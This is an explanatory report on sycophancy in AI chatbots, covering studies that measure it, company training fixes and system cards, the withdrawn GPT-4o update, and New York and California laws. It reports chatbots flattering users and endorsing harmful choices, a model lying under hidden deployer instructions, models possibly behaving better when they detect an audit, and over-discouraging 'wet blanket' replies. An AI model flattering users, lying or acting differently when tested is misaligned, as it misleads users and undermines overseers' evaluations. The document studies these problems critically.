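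A much smaller experiment suggests that a brief conversation can have a lasting influence. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgment. Their ratings moved in the intended direction, and the shift was larger at a two-week follow-up. But the experiment tested persuasion towards a chosen answer, sometimes a stricter one than people had started with, whereas a sycophantic chatbot mostly leaves people's views unchanged.

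### When does support become sycophancy?

Researchers also disagree about how to define sycophancy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*, defines it narrowly as output that affirms a user's stated belief whether or not the belief is correct. They test for it by adding a wrong answer to a factual question and checking whether the model moves towards that answer. Cheng and colleagues' broader definition also covers family quarrels, where no such test is possible.

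*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that they used the word for very different behaviours. In 44 papers, it covered models openly giving way on claims that can be checked. Only one dealt with models quietly lowering their standards to suit a user's supposed ability. The choice of which behaviour to measure can reverse a ranking. SycEval, a benchmark that measures whether models give in to factual rebuttals, ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while ELEPHANT ranks Gemini as the least. A law that limited "sycophancy" without naming the behaviour would let a company pick whichever benchmark favoured its model.

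Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, 94.3% of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. But the experts disagreed substantially about which behaviours qualify. Most counted open flattery and siding with a user's position as sycophancy, but they were divided over a reassuring tone, softened feedback and the avoidance of criticism. This dispute has little effect on the Science paper's main measure, which counts only explicit approval of what the user did. It affects scores that also count softened criticism, such as Klem and Peters's, more.

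Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a rule for telling the difference. A reply is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions:

1. The user gives a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a view of themselves.
2. The reply shifts towards that cue.
3. The shift makes the reply worse as a piece of reasoning, for example because it leaves a bad assumption unexamined or omits a needed correction.

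In the case of the Reddit poster who left rubbish bags on a tree, the complaint about missing bins is the cue, GPT-4o's praise meets the second condition, and its failure to question the complaint plausibly meets the third. A chatbot might also weigh the lost income and then agree with someone who turns down a promotion to spend more time with their children. The action endorsement rate would count both replies as approval, but only the first is sycophantic under this rule.

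Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that endorsement in reply to general advice questions may not always be harmful. Their comparison with human advisers is a rough substitute for the third condition. It rests on the assumption that a chatbot that approves far more often than the advisers do must be missing some of their objections. That is reasonable across thousands of replies, but it can't show that any particular reply was sycophantic. Li and colleagues' rule, which they have so far tried on 48 items, can be applied to a single reply, but someone has to decide what good reasoning required in that case.

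Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, object that the categories in ELEPHANT came from theory and that no one had checked whether people perceive them as distinct. Across their three studies, 877 ordinary people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated statements about the chatbot. The resulting eight-item scale has three components: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (for instance, "Showed excessive flattery") and excitement.

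Readers tended to see obsequious chatbots unfavourably and excited ones favourably, while uncritical agreement had a mixed reception. Sycophancy was also correlated with perceived empathy, so a developer who trains out sycophancy may lose some of that empathy too. In the Stanford experiments, agreement affected judgment but a warm tone made no detectable difference, which suggests that agreement matters more. A company could therefore remove the gushing that users dislike and leave the more influential agreement.

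### Which policies need proof of lasting harm?

The prevalence result alone is enough to justify requiring companies to measure and publish how often their chatbots side with users, provided that the rule names the behaviour and the baseline. People often ask for advice because they want an outside view, so they have an interest in knowing whether a chatbot systematically takes their side, even if this doesn't harm their friendships.

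An audit that can block a release needs more evidence. To set a limit, a regulator would have to know how harm varies with the level of sycophancy, but the Stanford experiments compared only two extremes. Conlon and Schwardmann tested two levels of sycophancy, but neither made people's choices more extreme than having no chat did. No experiment described here supports a particular cut-off.

Treating sycophancy as a distinct category of harm, especially if companies could be liable for it, depends most on evidence that is missing, namely studies that follow what people do after they close the app. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that even small effects could add up across hundreds of millions of users. That is possible, but it assumes that the effects persist outside the experiment, and it is hard to estimate from a small average change in a rating how many relationships would be damaged.

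Some evidence already supports the request that developers train for long-term outcomes. In the three-week trial, people felt better after talking to the flattering chatbot and found it more helpful, but they reported less satisfaction with their social lives. Cheng and colleagues feared that companies optimising for user satisfaction would get this kind of mixed result.

The claim that the market won't solve the problem depends on what users want. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles of chatbot, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Conlon and Schwardmann found that users rated their extra-sycophantic version as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. These results are compatible if people like roughly the amount of flattery they get now, in which case user demand would give companies little reason to increase or reduce it.

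The case for warnings depends more on whether they work than on how common sycophancy is or whether it causes long-term harm. The original team, which suggested warnings, has tested them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a flattering chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw no label, and others saw one of three banners throughout the chat. The first identified the chatbot as an AI. The second added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third also included a warning about harm to relationships and well-being.

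The two explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as less objective, but none of the banners detectably changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The experiment doesn't quite rule out a small benefit. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect below 0.15 standard deviations would be too small to matter, and the plausible range for the explicit warnings' effect on how right people felt includes an improvement of up to about 0.2. Even so, Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings may give people a false sense of protection and that developers need to improve the models themselves.

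## Will AI companies reduce sycophancy without being forced to?

If warnings don't protect users, it is mostly up to the companies that build the models to reduce sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues expect them to do too little, because flattery pleases customers. Anthropic and OpenAI have nevertheless reported large reductions, mostly on tests they designed and scored themselves. Outside researchers still find a lot of sycophancy in newer models.

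### Why flattery might pay

The argument that Cheng and colleagues make about incentives has four steps:

1. Users prefer flattering replies. They rate them higher, trust the model more and say they would come back.
2. Developers train models partly on users' ratings, so the models learn to flatter.
3. Flattery attracts users and keeps them, so a company that removed it would risk losing business.
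4. Companies therefore have little reason to remove it, and it persists unless someone outside the market steps in.

The team measured only the first step, and its evidence there is limited. It compared flattery with outright disapproval, and it asked people whether they would return but did not track whether they did. Cheng and colleagues hedge the second step, writing that training for user satisfaction "has likely already shifted" models towards appeasement. They hedge the third step less, but the study has no data on sales, subscriptions or decisions inside companies.

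The second step has the best support from other research. In preference training, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they would choose, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to score well with that model. If raters even slightly prefer replies that agree with the user, the chatbot can learn to agree. O'Brien cites a 2024 paper in which Anthropic researchers concluded that human preference judgments probably drive part of the sycophancy in AI assistants. They tested this on 266 common misconceptions, such as the idea that only volcanic activity forms mountains. According to Georgetown Law, the models that predict human preferences often scored a well-written reply that endorsed the misconception higher than a more accurate one.

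The third step is weaker because it depends on how a company makes money. A company that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computing behind every extra message, so it gains more from keeping people subscribed than from longer conversations. Advertising would strengthen the incentive to keep them chatting.

### Why the market might push the other way

Some customers lose money when a model agrees with their mistakes. O'Brien reports that researchers worry sycophantic AI could lead doctors to confirm their first hunch about a diagnosis instead of exploring further. A hospital that noticed this would have a good reason to switch suppliers, and so would a software firm whose coding assistant approved faulty code.

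But these customers mostly care about factual sycophancy. A hospital has little reason to check whether its diagnostic tool would side with a user in a family quarrel. Business demand would reduce that kind of sycophancy only if a model that learns to contradict doctors also becomes franker about personal matters. That could happen, since companies often sell the same model to businesses and the public.

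Legal liability is another pressure. The day before the Science study came out, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube liable for harms to children who used their services. In New Mexico, a jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health. AI companies can see the parallel, but those cases involved social media and serious injuries. People are unlikely to sue because a chatbot made them a bit too sure they were right in an argument, so fear of lawsuits probably pushes companies to work on delusions and self-harm first.

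Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in June 2026 that companies are still under pressure to ship products and that some of the technical problems remain unsolved. If she is right, a company could release a flattering chatbot even if it sincerely wanted to make a franker one.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's experience in 2025 supports both sides of this argument. The company released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April and withdrew it four days later. Users had reported that ChatGPT praised a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". It also said it was "proud" of someone who had stopped taking their medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls.

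According to Georgetown Law's account, OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and that this weakened the main signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI also admitted that it had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy, although it had published guidelines instructing its models not to be sycophantic.

This is the closest thing to a real-world test of the second step, since a company gave users' ratings more weight and got a more flattering model. But it didn't isolate the effect of the ratings. One of OpenAI's model designers also blamed the hidden instructions that the update launched with, and OpenAI said, in a passage Willison quotes, that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats had made the problem worse in some cases.

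The withdrawal shows that reputational damage can make a company act quickly. But the backlash was against flattery that anyone could recognise as absurd, and it removed the extra flattery while leaving the ordinary kind in place. The version of GPT-4o in the Stanford study, which predated the update, already approved of users in 91% of its clear replies to advice questions.

OpenAI promised new training techniques, more guardrails and broader testing. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

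### How the companies responded to the study

On the day the study was published, Associated Press (2026) reported that in December Anthropic had described its efforts to make its newest models "the least sycophantic of any to date". The other companies did not immediately reply. In O'Brien's later version of the story, none of the companies commented directly on the study, but Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent work on sycophancy.

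Five weeks after the study, Anthropic published a more substantial piece of research, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The company used an automated tool to analyse a random sample of a million conversations from March and April. Keeping one conversation per user left about 639,000, of which some 38,000 involved people asking what they should do in their personal lives. Anthropic then used a Claude model to judge whether the chatbot was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly.

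Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of these guidance conversations. The rate was 38% for spirituality and 25% for relationships. Relationship conversations made up 12% of the guidance conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones (12% × 25% = 3%, out of 9%). Anthropic therefore focused its training on relationship conversations.

The Stanford team's 87% for advice questions includes approval that the user may have deserved, whereas Anthropic's 9% counts only conversations in which its judge thought Claude had been excessively agreeable. A chatbot could easily score high on one measure and low on the other, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

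Anthropic's explanation that Claude is more sycophantic in relationship conversations because users push back more often is only partly convincing. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% on average in other areas, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But if pushback adds nine points to the rate of sycophancy, six percentage points more pushback should raise the rate in relationship conversations by only about half a point, and the gap to explain is about 16 points. Either pushback has a much stronger effect in relationship conversations, or most of the gap comes from something else, such as users giving only one side of the story, which Anthropic also mentions.

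The company then trained its next models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, on invented conversations about relationships that imitated the ways users push back. To test the result, it collected real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic and which users had shared through the feedback button. The new model read part of each conversation, with the earlier replies presented as its own, and then had to continue it. This is a hard test because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written.

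On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. It also improved in other areas of personal guidance, which is some evidence that frankness in one kind of conversation can carry over to others. In one example, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user pushed back. Opus 4.7 replied that the messages weren't clingy, but the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

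Anthropic acknowledges that it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data, since many things change between models. The choice of test conversations may also favour newer models. Anthropic picked conversations in which older models had failed, and Huang and Cai found that even closely related models give in on quite different prompts. A new model could therefore do better in those conversations but fail in others that the test doesn't include.

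### What the newest system cards report

A system card is the safety report that a company issues with a new model. Anthropic's cards include results from an automated audit, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the method. One AI model, the investigator, runs about 4,100 sessions with the model being tested, based on a list of about 2,100 scenarios. It can pose as a user, write hidden instructions, or rewind a conversation and try something else. Another model then scores each transcript on several dozen kinds of behaviour.

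This covers far more situations than a fixed list of Reddit posts. But Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on which scenarios are included. So a halved score doesn't necessarily mean that users encounter half as much flattery.

The largest reported reduction comes from an audit of this type. According to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), a fact-checking note on company claims, Anthropic found that its three Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1. All four models are newer than Claude Sonnet 3.7, the only Claude model in the Stanford study.

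In June 2026, Anthropic reported in the card for Claude Sonnet 5 that sycophancy had "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6. But what it calls "wet blanket" responses, in which the model is excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising, had become slightly more common. One would expect this side effect if training pushes a model towards criticism in general. The effect appears to be small so far, but a company that reported only its sycophancy score would miss it.

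The September card is more mixed. On overall misaligned behaviour, a much broader category than sycophancy, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Sonnet 5. It was also less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When given hidden instructions to lie, it complied more often if it judged the harm to be low. This is deference to whoever deploys the model, not to the user, so it isn't sycophancy in the Stanford sense. But a company that wanted its chatbot to flatter customers would presumably use such instructions.

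Models may also behave better in an audit because they can tell they are being tested. Anthropic examines a model's internal activity for signs that it treats the situation as a test and lets this affect a substantive choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's judge found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic had described the effects as modest. If models are franker when they suspect a test, audits would understate their sycophancy, but nobody has shown that this happens.

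OpenAI's recent reports describe some relevant improvements in testing. In an August 2026 update on its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI said it runs its safety tests, including those on mental health, at the lowest reasoning settings it offers, because most people use the models that way. This partly answers the worry that companies test something different from what the public uses. The update also included, for the first time, tests designed for users under 18.

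In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its Sol model in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That is good for customers who need accurate work, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT has become more willing to tell people that they owe someone an apology.

### How the main fixes work

The easiest fix, which Cheng suggested to reporters, is to have the chatbot begin its reply with "wait a minute". A language model writes one piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it, including the model's own words. After "wait a minute", an objection is a more natural continuation than praise. Anthropic's test relies on the same tendency, since a model that has already flattered the user is less likely to stop.

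A company could add this instruction without retraining its model. But because the phrase comes before the model has assessed the case, it may lead to objections even when the user did nothing wrong. That would lower a sycophancy score without improving the advice. Stanford University's article on the finding gives no figure for the size of the effect. The phrase would also be tiresome at the top of every reply, so a developer would probably want to hide it.

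Another fix changes the user's message before the model answers it. The UK AI Security Institute found that models flatter less when they first turn a statement into a question. This fits with what Daniel Khashabi, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told O'Brien, that "the more emphatic you are, the more sycophantic the model is". For example, the software could turn "I was obviously right to skip my brother's wedding" into "Was it right to skip the wedding?", which leaves the model with less of an opinion to agree with. But the question still contains only the user's version of events, so this can't correct a one-sided story.

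Retraining is a deeper change because it affects which replies the model learns to prefer. In Anthropic's method, Claude writes two replies to each invented scenario, and a separate copy of Claude grades them against the company's written principles for how the model should behave. The grade doesn't depend on whether a reply pleases the user in the moment, so the method directly addresses the second step of the incentive argument.

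The weak point is that the grader is a copy of Claude. If Claude fails to recognize some kind of flattery, the grader may miss it too, and the training would then not reduce it. Anthropic also used a Claude model to measure the results, although its staff checked a small subset by hand. An outside test with a different judge would be more convincing.

### How far has sycophancy fallen?

Sycophancy has fallen on the companies' own measures, in some cases by half or more. The table lists the reported changes.

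| Newer model | Compared with | Test | Change in sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 models (*R0057/2026-04-01/C018*) | Claude Opus 4.1 | automated audit | 70–85% lower |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 4.6 | relationship conversations in which older models had failed | about half |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | tests for the system card | "markedly improved" |
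| GPT-5 (*R0057/2026-04-01/C018*) | earlier OpenAI models | OpenAI's evaluations | "substantial" improvement |

These figures come from different tests, and a large fall on one may correspond to a small fall on another. Multiplying them together therefore would not show that sycophancy in Claude has almost disappeared.

OpenAI had reported substantial progress in reducing sycophancy in GPT-5, but when Cheng and colleagues tested the model for the Stanford study, it still approved of users about twice as often as humans did on the advice questions. Both findings can be true if OpenAI mostly reduced other kinds of sycophancy, or if the rate started out very high.

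Klem and Peters's tests of 2026 models are the best independent evidence on newer chatbots. On the public websites, more than half of each chatbot's results counted as sycophantic, and ChatGPT did clearly worse than the others. But Klem and Peters didn't run the same test on the 2025 models, so they can't show a trend.

Their two-sided test allows a rough comparison over time. DeepSeek's 2026 model cleared both parties in 43% of pairs on its website and 82% through the API, compared with an average of 48% in the earlier benchmark by Cheng's team. The prompts weren't identical, but there is no sign of a large drop in these results.

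One independent study does report a decline in sycophancy between model generations, but its models are mostly older than those in the Stanford study. In *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026) gave three models from 2024 353 opinions about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. Each prompt attributed the opinion to a friend and asked the model to agree, disagree or stay neutral. The models agreed much less often than older ones had in an earlier experiment with the same opinions.

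Most of the replies were neutral, however. Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed with only 11 of the 353 opinions in English and disagreed with 14. Avoiding an answer is better than endorsing whatever the user's friend thinks, but it isn't much use to someone who wants an honest second opinion. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of sycophancy in this test, because a model may agree with an opinion on its merits.

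The results also varied widely by language, which is harder to explain by the merits of the opinions. The table shows how often each model agreed with the same 353 opinions in English and Arabic.

| Model | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3% | 21% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 45% |

Aldahlawi and colleagues suspect that developers' fixes work better in English and other languages with plenty of training data. In Arabic, Gemini disagreed with more than half of the opinions, while GPT-4o mini disagreed with none.

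## What have lawmakers and regulators done about sycophancy?

At least one American law now bans sycophancy by name. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it protects users under 18. In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom had signed a different child-safety law, an earlier version of which also restricted sycophancy. Both laws are about children, whereas the participants in the Stanford experiments had a mean age of 38.

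### New York's ban on flattery

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), the text that Hochul signed, lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that companies may not offer to minors. One is generating outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". Others include claiming to be human, encouraging a child to keep conversations secret and promoting self-harm.

The law covers general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, despite the word "companion". It applies to any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". Customer-service bots and research tools are exempt only if they can't respond on other topics. Systems that businesses use internally are also exempt. The duty falls on the operator, meaning whoever provides the chatbot to the user. A shop that uses another firm's model in its own chat window could therefore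 be liable for what the model writes.

The state attorney general enforces the law and can seek damages, a court order and penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The restrictions will also affect some adults. An operator may provide the banned features only to users it has identified as adults through an accepted age check. Until the attorney general's own rules on age checks apply, ticking a box to confirm that you are over 18 doesn't count. Brinsa (2026) writes in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that everyone gets the child's version until they prove they are an adult. Adults who refuse the check might therefore get a franker chatbot.

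The final text doesn't define flattery or sycophancy. The first version, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (January 2026), was narrower on this point because it banned only outputs that put flattery or sycophancy ahead of the user's safety. It would have allowed a chatbot to tell a 14-year-old that a mediocre poem was brilliant, which the final wording might prohibit. Legislators also removed a right for injured people to sue and a ban on chatbots calling themselves "I".

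The law also prohibits outputs framed as the chatbot's "personal opinions", even if the user asks for them, and this could work against the aim of the flattery ban. If a teenager asks whether they were wrong to skip a friend's birthday, "You did nothing wrong" may be sycophancy, and "I think you owe your friend an apology" may be a personal opinion. The chatbot could still point out that the friend was probably hurt, which is perhaps the better answer, but a cautious operator might have it avoid such questions.

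### California's audits

California's law, SB 1119, relies more on procedure. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after interacting with ChatGPT. According to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026), operators of companion chatbots must assess risks to children, offer parental controls and have independent child-safety audits. They must also take measures to stop chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support.

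The bill's treatment of sycophancy is clearest in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis that the committee's staff prepared for a hearing on 1 July. It describes the bill as amended on 25 June, which required operators to prevent "excessively sycophantic" replies to children. That version used a test with two parts:

1. A reply is sycophantic if it validates the user's preferences or desires and its main purpose or effect is to optimise engagement, meaning how much people use the product.
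2. It is excessively sycophantic if it is likely to substantially subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision-making or choice.

These definitions may not match the signed law, because LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists two further rounds of amendments in August. Brinsa says the final law generally requires "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviours, which is more lenient than New York's ban.

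The June definition also requires much more than the endorsement rate that Cheng and colleagues used. A California prosecutor would have had to show that the chatbot approved of what a child did, that the approval mainly served to increase use, and that it was likely to impair the child's judgement. The Stanford experiments offer some evidence of impaired judgement, but no evidence about children.

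The best evidence on engagement would come from inside the companies. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists questions an investigator could ask, including whether a company has compared flattering and less flattering versions of its chatbot to see which retains more users, and whether executives responsible for sycophancy earn more when the number of users grows.

| | New York, S. 9051-B | California, SB 1119 |
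|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | operators of most conversational AI | operators of companion chatbots |
| Rule on sycophancy | no flattery or sycophancy towards minors | June version: prevent "excessively sycophantic" replies to children |
| Required testing | none, apart from age checks | risk assessments and independent audits |
| Who enforces it | attorney general | June version: public prosecutors, and minors who suffer actual harm |
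| Maximum civil penalty | $25,000 per violation | June version: $5,000 per negligent violation and $15,000 per intentional one, for each child |
| Status in December 2026 | signed, in force from 1 January 2027 | signed; June version set a deadline of 1 July 2027 for the main safeguards |

### How close is this to the audit the researchers wanted?

California has come closest to the pre-deployment behavioural audit that Cheng and colleagues proposed. *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that operators will have to assess risks before they release new products. Companies do these assessments themselves. A separate independent audit is meant to determine whether the developer is complying with the law, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). An auditor could check that a company has a policy on sycophancy without measuring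 how often its chatbot sides with users.

The June version gave the state attorney general until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for audits, which would begin 180 days later, so the first audits might not start until mid-2028. The audit reports would be confidential, so parents couldn't use them to compare chatbots, although researchers could apply for access to anonymised data.

Even so, those rules are the most obvious place for a measure like the endorsement rate. The audits would still leave out adults, and the auditor would need a baseline for children's questions, which the Stanford team did not collect.

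New York's law takes almost the opposite approach. It bans the behaviour but doesn't require anyone to measure it, so the attorney general will probably depend on complaints. The law requires a public website for these. Complaints may work for sexual content or encouragement of self-harm, which a parent would recognise in a chat log. They seem less suited to sycophancy, since few teenagers are likely to complain that a chatbot agreed with them.

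### What influence did the study have?

The study reached California legislators through analyses of two parallel bills. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026) cited it on 21 April, less than four weeks after publication, and the July analysis of SB 1119 repeated the passage.

Both analyses misreport the study's best-known number to legislators. They say AI validated deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did, but the figure mostly or entirely reflects the ordinary advice questions and the Reddit posts. The committee's version makes the finding sound more alarming and omits how readily chatbots approve of everyday conduct, the result that matters most for ordinary users.

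Legislators in California and New York had raised sycophancy before the study came out, so the study at most strengthened their case. The California Legislature's *AB 1064*, an analysis of a 2025 bill that Newsom vetoed, described companion chatbots' tendency to appease users and called it sycophancy. The first draft of New York's bill mentioned sycophancy by name two months before the Science paper came out. Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed that bill with the state attorney general's office and the advocacy group Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*.

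The National Association of Attorneys General also cited the study in its August brief, under a heading that calls sycophancy "a feature and not a bug". The brief is a reading list with commentary for the staff of state attorneys general. It summarises the study's findings and links to Georgetown Law's questions, but doesn't recommend enforcement.

### Could existing consumer law protect adults?

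State attorneys general can also use consumer protection laws, which generally prohibit unfair or deceptive business practices regardless of the user's age. Forty-two attorneys general have told several major AI developers that sycophantic outputs may fall under these laws. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they call "sycophantic and delusional outputs" dark patterns, a term for designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make.

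Attorneys general have said in a letter that flattery can be a dark pattern, which California law already defines as an interface with the substantial effect of "subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". The June version of SB 1119 defined excessive sycophancy in nearly the same words. If a court agreed with the letter, an attorney general might not need a new law to act against flattery. But the letter is only the attorneys general's view, and it's much harder to show that praise changed what someone did than to show that a more typical dark pattern, such as a hidden cancel button, did.

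Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. Levy doesn't mention sycophancy among the allegations, so it's unclear whether the case will test this theory. If it does, the states will need to identify something deceptive or unfair that OpenAI told its customers or did to them, because a high endorsement rate alone would not be enough.

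### Other states, Congress and the White House

When the study appeared, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that Tennessee and Oregon had passed their own AI laws, but he didn't specify which Tennessee law he meant. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, September 2026) compares state laws on companion chatbots. It includes Oregon's SB 1546, which takes effect in 2027, but no Tennessee law.

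The 12 laws focus on telling users that they are talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to suicidal users and stopping chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. These rules may prevent serious harm, but they mostly address sycophancy indirectly, if at all. Telling users that a chatbot is an AI is particularly unlikely to help, since neither the Stanford experiment on labels nor the later trial of warning banners found that doing so made flattery less influential.

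The laws also differ in which products they cover. Google and other companies have sought state rules that exempt some of their key products, according to *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026). Such exemptions would matter a lot for sycophancy because the Stanford study tested general-purpose chatbots, not virtual friends.

The White House framework of March 2026 would have Congress set a national AI policy that overrides the states' "patchwork" of rules. The administration has asked Congress to leave in place state laws that protect children from harmful chatbots, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026*. In late October, Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. By then, New York and California had gone ahead with their new laws despite President Trump's warnings to states.

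If Congress adopted the framework with that exception, the New York and California laws would have a good chance of surviving because they protect minors. The exception would not cover a state law requiring sycophancy audits for chatbots that adults use, so the Stanford team's proposal would then depend on Congress.

The GUARD Act, the most advanced federal bill on chatbots, would prohibit companies from providing companion chatbots to minors, according to the ABA Journal. Senators introduced it in October 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously. MultiState warns that it could override some state laws. The bill doesn't aim to make chatbots less sycophantic toward other users.

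### The European Union, Britain and China

The European Union's AI Act doesn't mention sycophancy, but its ban on manipulation covers adults. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. National authorities can fine companies that violate it up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover.

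Ordinary sycophancy would be hard to fit into this article. A company whose chatbot learned from users' ratings to flatter them could argue that it never set out to manipulate anyone. A half-point fall in someone's willingness to apologise is also unlikely to count as significant harm. The article would be more relevant if a company knowingly used flattery to keep a vulnerable person from seeking help.

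Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, which the regulator Ofcom enforces, mainly covers illegal content and content that is harmful to children, such as encouragement of suicide. Neither category includes a chatbot wrongly telling an adult they have nothing to apologise for. China's internet regulator addressed emotional dependence more directly in its December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI, which told providers not to design their services to replace social contact or make users dependent. This is close to the worry about "dependence" in the Science paper's title, but the draft targets the purpose of a design and wouldn't by itself limit how often a chatbot agrees with people.

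### The case against regulating sycophancy

The main practical objection is that flattery is hard to define precisely. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection and AI governance, told Levy that several categories in New York's law are broad or undefined. Her organisation gives the example of a chatbot that praises a child for confiding in it. A frightened child may need that encouragement, but the law might treat it as illegal flattery.

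The problem is worse because New York's ban applies "at any point" during an interaction. Brinsa notes that a single unexpected reply might make an operator liable. If a chatbot flattered teenagers in only one reply out of 1,000, and every such reply counted as a violation, it would commit 1,000 violations over a million replies, with maximum penalties of $25 million. A court may well not count violations this way, but a company that fears this outcome would have reason to make its chatbot cold or to exclude teenagers.

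Supporters can reply that the attorney general has the power to issue clarifying rules, and that courts often apply broad words such as "deceptive" case by case. California's June version addressed the problem differently, by applying only to excessive sycophancy. That protects harmless encouragement but makes the rule hard to enforce, because the prosecutor has to prove an effect on the child's judgement. A simpler rule would also catch some kind words, and the research so far doesn't give legislators a clear way to avoid this tradeoff.

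Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, argues that the law's vague language also raises First Amendment concerns. American courts are usually suspicious of laws that restrict speech based on its content, and a ban on flattery does this more plainly than a limit on hours of use. Protecting children doesn't always justify such restrictions. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors.

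Because New York's law bans "design features", the state could argue that it is regulating a product and not an opinion. But the law identifies most of those features by the words they produce, so a judge might not accept the distinction. Courts also have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies. A duty to measure sycophancy and publish the results would probably be easier to defend than a ban because it would not restrict what the chatbot writes, though companies sometimes challenge forced disclosures too.

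The business group Tech:NYC also says companies might have to restrict tutoring tools, homework help and coding assistants. The Business Council of New York State made a similar complaint about an earlier draft in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, pointing out that the draft's ban on "I" would stop a shopping assistant from writing "I found three options for you". Legislators dropped that ban, so some of the criticism worked. But they kept the broad definition of which chatbots the law covers, probably because children can get attached to a homework helper as well as to a virtual friend.

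*AI Companions Risk Over Regulation With State Legislation* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, compares fears of addictive chatbots with earlier fears about television, video games and social media. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York bill in the Assembly, took the opposite view. Before the Assembly passed the bill unanimously, he told Bloomberg Government that lawmakers had to act to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's (*AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*). His argument is strong for the provisions on self-harm but weaker for a ban on all flattery, because there is still little evidence that everyday flattery does lasting damage.

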